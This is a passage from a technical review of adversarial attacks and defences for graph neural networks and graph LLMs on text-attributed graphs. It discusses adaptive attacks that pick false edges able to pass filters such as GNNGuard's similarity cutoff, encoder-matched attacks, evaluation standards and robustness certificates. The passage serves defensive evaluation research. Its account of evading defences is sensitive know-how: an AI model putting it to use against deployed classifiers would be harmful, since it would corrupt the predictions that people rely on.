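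The fixed similarity cutoff of 0.5 may also suit some graphs poorly. It is far above Guardual's testing cutoff for Reddit, so the edge check could flag many ordinary nodes there. It is below Guardual's cutoff for PubMed, so the check could miss false edges in that graph. Computing a separate cutoff for each graph would be easy to test.

### AutoGCN

Lei and colleagues replaced the LLM with a GCN to test whether a GNN could use the same method. This version, AutoGCN, was much less accurate than SFT-auto under both kinds of attack. SFT-auto was also 6.2 to 17.4 times as good at detecting altered texts. If that comparison uses a rate that cannot exceed 100%, AutoGCN's detection rate was at most about 16% on its best dataset and 6% on its worst.

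Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the LLM's better understanding of language. The GCN's averaging may be another cause. Suppose a paper's false text has the vector (0, 1) and its four genuine neighbours have (1, 0). The mean of all five vectors is (0.8, 0.2). A genuine machine-learning paper with the vector (1, 0) has the same mean if three of its neighbours also have (1, 0) and the fourth, a database paper, has (0, 1). After a layer that computes a plain mean, the GCN cannot distinguish the rewritten paper from the genuine one.

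GraphSAGE keeps a separate vector for the paper itself, which would preserve the difference. Running the same detection method with GraphSAGE and a good sentence encoder would show how much of AutoGCN's failure comes from averaging. If GraphSAGE also failed, a defender could still use the LLM only to flag false texts. A GNN would then do the classification, ignoring the flagged texts and using the neighbours instead.

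## Attackers who know the defence

In most of the structural tests so far, researchers computed false edges on an undefended GCN and then applied the same edges to every defence. A fixed attack like this can make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attacker may waste many changes on edges that the defence removes. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, so it is a harder test.

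### Seven GNN defences re-tested

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by method. Before running any experiments, they chose seven well-known ones to attack: GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RobustGCN and the soft median with diffusion. Their attacker knew the data, the model's trained weights and every part of the defence.

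To compare defences across attack budgets, they measured how long each one stays more accurate than a classifier that ignores edges. If *c*(*b*) is the accuracy when the attacker changes a share *b* of the edges, and *a* is the accuracy of the classifier without edges, the score is

$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a\big)\, db$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the two accuracies become equal. Suppose a defence starts ten points ahead and loses this lead steadily, reaching zero when the attacker has changed 10% of the edges. If an adaptive attack removes the lead at 6%, the score falls by 40%.

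Mujkanovic and colleagues measured the same average fall, 40%, when they replaced fixed attacks with adaptive ones. For attacks on single nodes, they instead measured robustness by the whole area under the accuracy curve. The 40% is therefore a loss of measured robustness, not a loss of 40 points in accuracy.

Under the strongest attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences were less accurate than a plain GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their inventors had reported. GCN-SVD did worst. Its accuracy on Cora ML, a citation graph about the size of Cora, fell below 24% when the attacker changed only about 100 edges, or 2% of the total.

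The fixed attacks made defences look stronger than they were because many defences rely on a property that separates genuine edges from the false edges added by one particular attack, often Nettack. An attacker who knows the property can choose false edges that also have it. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to find a first successful attack on GCN-Jaccard and three days to find one on GCN-SVD. Removing genuine edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median, which cannot restore deleted edges.

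These tests used word-based features, so they leave open how much of GNNGuard's larger gain with RoBERTa features an adaptive attack would remove.

### An attack aimed at GNNGuard's filter

Lei and colleagues let the attacker change only edges whose RoBERTa similarity exceeded a minimum, which they set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The attack hurt GNNGuard most when this minimum was close to GNNGuard's own cutoff.

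If GNNGuard's similarity cutoff is 0.5, an attacker who sets a minimum similarity of 0.3 for false edges wastes changes on those between 0.3 and 0.5, which GNNGuard removes. With a minimum of 0.7, every false edge passes the filter, but papers this similar usually belong to the same class, so linking them does little harm. A minimum of 0.5 also avoids the filter and gives the attacker more harmful edges to choose from. Lei and colleagues seem to reverse the two causes, attributing the weaker attacks at low minimums to a lack of potency and those at high minimums to GNNGuard's filtering.

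The restriction generally made the attack weaker against other defences, especially on Cora and WikiCS. An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use must therefore choose between evading GNNGuard and doing more damage to other models. On PubMed, however, a minimum of 0.5 produced the strongest attack against every method tested, because PubMed's texts are so alike that this minimum excludes few of the edges an attacker would want.

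Guardual probably has the same weakness as GNNGuard. Its cutoffs follow from the texts, the encoder and the known classes, so an attacker with the same information can estimate them, and keeping them secret would add little protection.

This test was also milder than the earlier ones on GNNs. The attacker accounted for the similarity filter but, as far as the described settings show, computed the changes on a GCN rather than on GNNGuard itself.

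### When attacker and defender use the same text encoder

An attacker can also adapt to the defender's text encoder. Lei and colleagues computed the 20% structural evasion attack on GCNs with different encoders and applied the resulting attacks to several models. The table shows accuracy (%) under attack. GCN, RUNG and LLaGA use RoBERTa features, while SFT-neighbor takes the texts directly as input.

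| Model | Attacker's encoder | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Word counts | 73.3 | 62.7 | 82.9 | 31.5 |
| GCN | MiniLM | 68.4 | 54.2 | 83.6 | 28.3 |
| GCN | RoBERTa | 69.4 | 63.6 | 82.7 | 20.9 |
| RUNG | Word counts | 84.6 | 73.3 | 90.7 | 82.7 |
| RUNG | MiniLM | 83.8 | 73.9 | 90.6 | 82.5 |
| RUNG | RoBERTa | 84.3 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| LLaGA | Word counts | 75.2 | 66.4 | 87.4 | 67.0 |
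| LLaGA | RoBERTa | 72.9 | 67.2 | 86.7 | 60.5 |
| SFT-neighbor | Word counts | 82.6 | 74.2 | 92.3 | 84.1 |
| SFT-neighbor | RoBERTa | 81.2 | 71.8 | 94.7 | 86.2 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that attacks work best when the attacker and defender use the same encoder. For the GCN, this held in only eight of twelve cases across three defender encoders and four datasets. On Cora and CiteSeer, MiniLM produced a stronger attack on RoBERTa features than RoBERTa did. An attacker may therefore need only a sentence encoder similar to the defender's.

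On WikiCS, the attack with a matching encoder reduced LLaGA's accuracy by 6.5 points more than the word-count attack did. The differences on Cora and PubMed were smaller, and on CiteSeer the matching attack was slightly weaker. Most results for LLaGA under structural evasion come from the word-count attack, so they probably overstate its robustness somewhat.

The results for SFT-neighbor are harder to interpret. Lei and colleagues' main results for what appears to be the same word-count attack are 71.5% on CiteSeer and 94.7% on PubMed, which differ from the table by 2.7 and 2.4 points. These gaps are about as large as the apparent effects of the encoder. SFT-neighbor also has no separate text encoder for the attacker to match.

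RUNG's accuracy varied by less than a point. This shows that its protection does not depend on the attacker using a different encoder, but the false edges still came from an attack on a GCN. An attacker who computed the edges on RUNG itself could look for ones that its distance cutoff keeps. RUNG also collapsed under BadGraph, the combined attack by Chen and colleagues, which is another reason not to treat these stable scores as a worst case.

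### What a fair test needs

The attack has to be strong enough to separate good defences from bad ones. If it lowers every model's accuracy by only a point, the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy. Lei and colleagues tested two attacks on a GCN tuned on validation data. On Cora, Mettack lowered its accuracy from 82.9% to 77.9%, while HeuristicAttack lowered it to 70.3%. On CiteSeer, Mettack was the stronger attack, lowering accuracy from 71.7% to 68.8%, while HeuristicAttack lowered it to 70.6%. A single attack can therefore give a misleading result on some graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks and used the most damaging one for each model and budget.

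Some recent work still tests against only one attack. *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) introduces RTA, a model that retrieves context from beyond a node's neighbours. Under SGA, a structural attack, RTA scored 80.3% on Photo and 84.5% on Computer, well above the GNN defences it was compared with. The robustness figure leaves out clean accuracy, so it does not show how much accuracy each model lost under attack. An attack on RTA would also have to interfere with its retrieval, which SGA was not designed to do.

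The models compared should also have similar clean accuracy. A model that assigns every node to the same class loses no accuracy under any attack. RobustGCN with Mistral-7B features seems to have predicted a single class in this way on some graphs. Lei and colleagues excluded several LLM-based methods whose clean accuracy was far below that of ordinary supervised models.

A test must also specify what the model can access during training. In a transductive test, the training graph includes the test nodes with their texts and edges, but not their classes. In an inductive test, the test nodes are absent until prediction.

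A transductive test suits poisoning, because the attacker corrupts the same graph that the defender uses for training and prediction. Evasion is better tested inductively, because in a transductive test a model that has memorised the clean test nodes would appear robust without protecting a new paper that arrives with false citations. According to Lei and colleagues, the evasion tests in *TrustGLM*, which tried adversarial training on LLaGA and GraphPrompter, were transductive.

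The attacker should target the complete defended model, including any filter, detector or second prediction. On a text-attributed graph, the attacker should also be able to change the texts. Ma and colleagues found that adding a text attack to a structural attack usually did more damage, although TAPE sometimes became more accurate. For future work, they suggest a stronger attack in which the attacker repeatedly makes whichever edge or text change does the most harm.

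*GPromptShield* (2026) argues that defences fail adaptive tests because they depend on hand-picked properties of false edges. As an alternative, it describes training a detector on edges generated by attacks, without specifying in advance how they differ from genuine ones. The detector still depends on which attacks supplied its training examples, and an adaptive test would have to include the detector as well.

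### Have GraphLLM defences met this standard?

None of the GraphLLM defences covered so far has clearly faced an attack adapted to the complete defended model. Lei and colleagues' encoder tests included only undefended versions of LLaGA and SFT-neighbor, and their adaptive tests did not include SFT-auto. Their public code lists only one attack as designed around a defence, and it targets GNNGuard's similarity filter.

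Lei and colleagues also classify *TrustGLM* and the study by Olatunji and colleagues, which introduced GaLGuard, as having no adaptive attacks. The text test in *TrustGLM* may be closer to an adaptive attack than this classification suggests. It uses TextHoaxer, which runs against the target model itself, so repeating it on a retrained model would take the retraining into account. The structural attacks in *TrustGLM* were computed on a GCN and did not take the retraining into account.

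The most informative test of SFT-auto would use false texts and false edges that support the same wrong class, so both of its checks would have little to detect.

Attacks with some of this consistency already exist. *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one on three GraphLLMs and four datasets. It assumes the attacker has the clean graph and the training labels but cannot query the victim model. The attack plans text and edge changes together, and it improved the success rate by 7.02% on average over the strongest earlier attacks.

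Li and colleagues also had an LLM rate how plausible each connection was. Earlier attacks produced graphs with many more implausible connections than the original, while theirs came much closer to the original. They argue that a GraphLLM can more easily disregard text and edge changes that don't fit together. If so, GraphLLMs may have resisted older attacks partly because the texts and edges were badly matched. More plausible edges would also be harder for a purifier such as LLM4RGNN to detect. But this attacker knows nothing about the victim's defence, so a model that resisted the attack would still need an adaptive test.

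Computation is one obstacle to such tests. To find exactly which false edge is most harmful for one Cora paper, an evaluator would have to run SFT-neighbor with each of about 2,700 possible new neighbours. At 0.7 seconds per run, the time Mistral-7B took to rate an edge for LLM4RGNN, this would take about half an hour. Finding one edge for each of 120 target papers, the number Mujkanovic and colleagues used per data split, would take about 63 hours. SFT-auto could take twice as long. Processing several prompts at once would shorten this, so an adaptive test on a sample of nodes is slow but feasible.

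Reusing old attacks is a much easier first check. Mujkanovic and colleagues published the perturbed graphs from their adaptive attacks so that others could test new defences on them. If a defence fails on one of these graphs, it is not robust in the worst case. Passing is much weaker evidence, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack designed for a particular model was stronger than any attack transferred from another. GCN-SVD, for example, would have passed part of the check if the graphs designed against it had been left out.

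### Robustness certificates

A model's accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, since a stronger attack may exist. Robustness certificates give a lower bound, because each one proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular prediction. If the strongest known attack lowers accuracy to 70% and certificates cover correct predictions for 40% of the nodes, the worst-case accuracy lies between 40% and 70%.

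The results so far for LLaGA, GraphPrompter, GraphGPT and SFT-neighbor are accuracies under particular attacks, so they don't guarantee a minimum accuracy under other attacks. This report leaves open whether anyone has certified a GraphLLM.

A simple certificate is possible in principle for the neighbour-text design suggested earlier, which classifies the target once with each neighbour, if it takes a majority vote instead of a median. If the winning class has $v_1$ votes and the next has $v_2$, each added or removed edge can reduce the lead by at most one vote. The prediction is therefore safe against *r* edge changes if

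$$r < v_1 - v_2$$

If a paper has six neighbours and they vote five to one, changing any three edges cannot alter the result. A paper with two neighbours that agree is guaranteed to withstand only one change. The model must count every neighbour, because a limit of six would let one false edge displace a genuine vote and reduce the lead by two.

This certificate covers edges but not the target's text. That text appears in every run, so an attacker who rewrites it could change all the votes at once. Rewriting one neighbour's text can switch a vote from the winning class to its rival, which cuts the lead by two.
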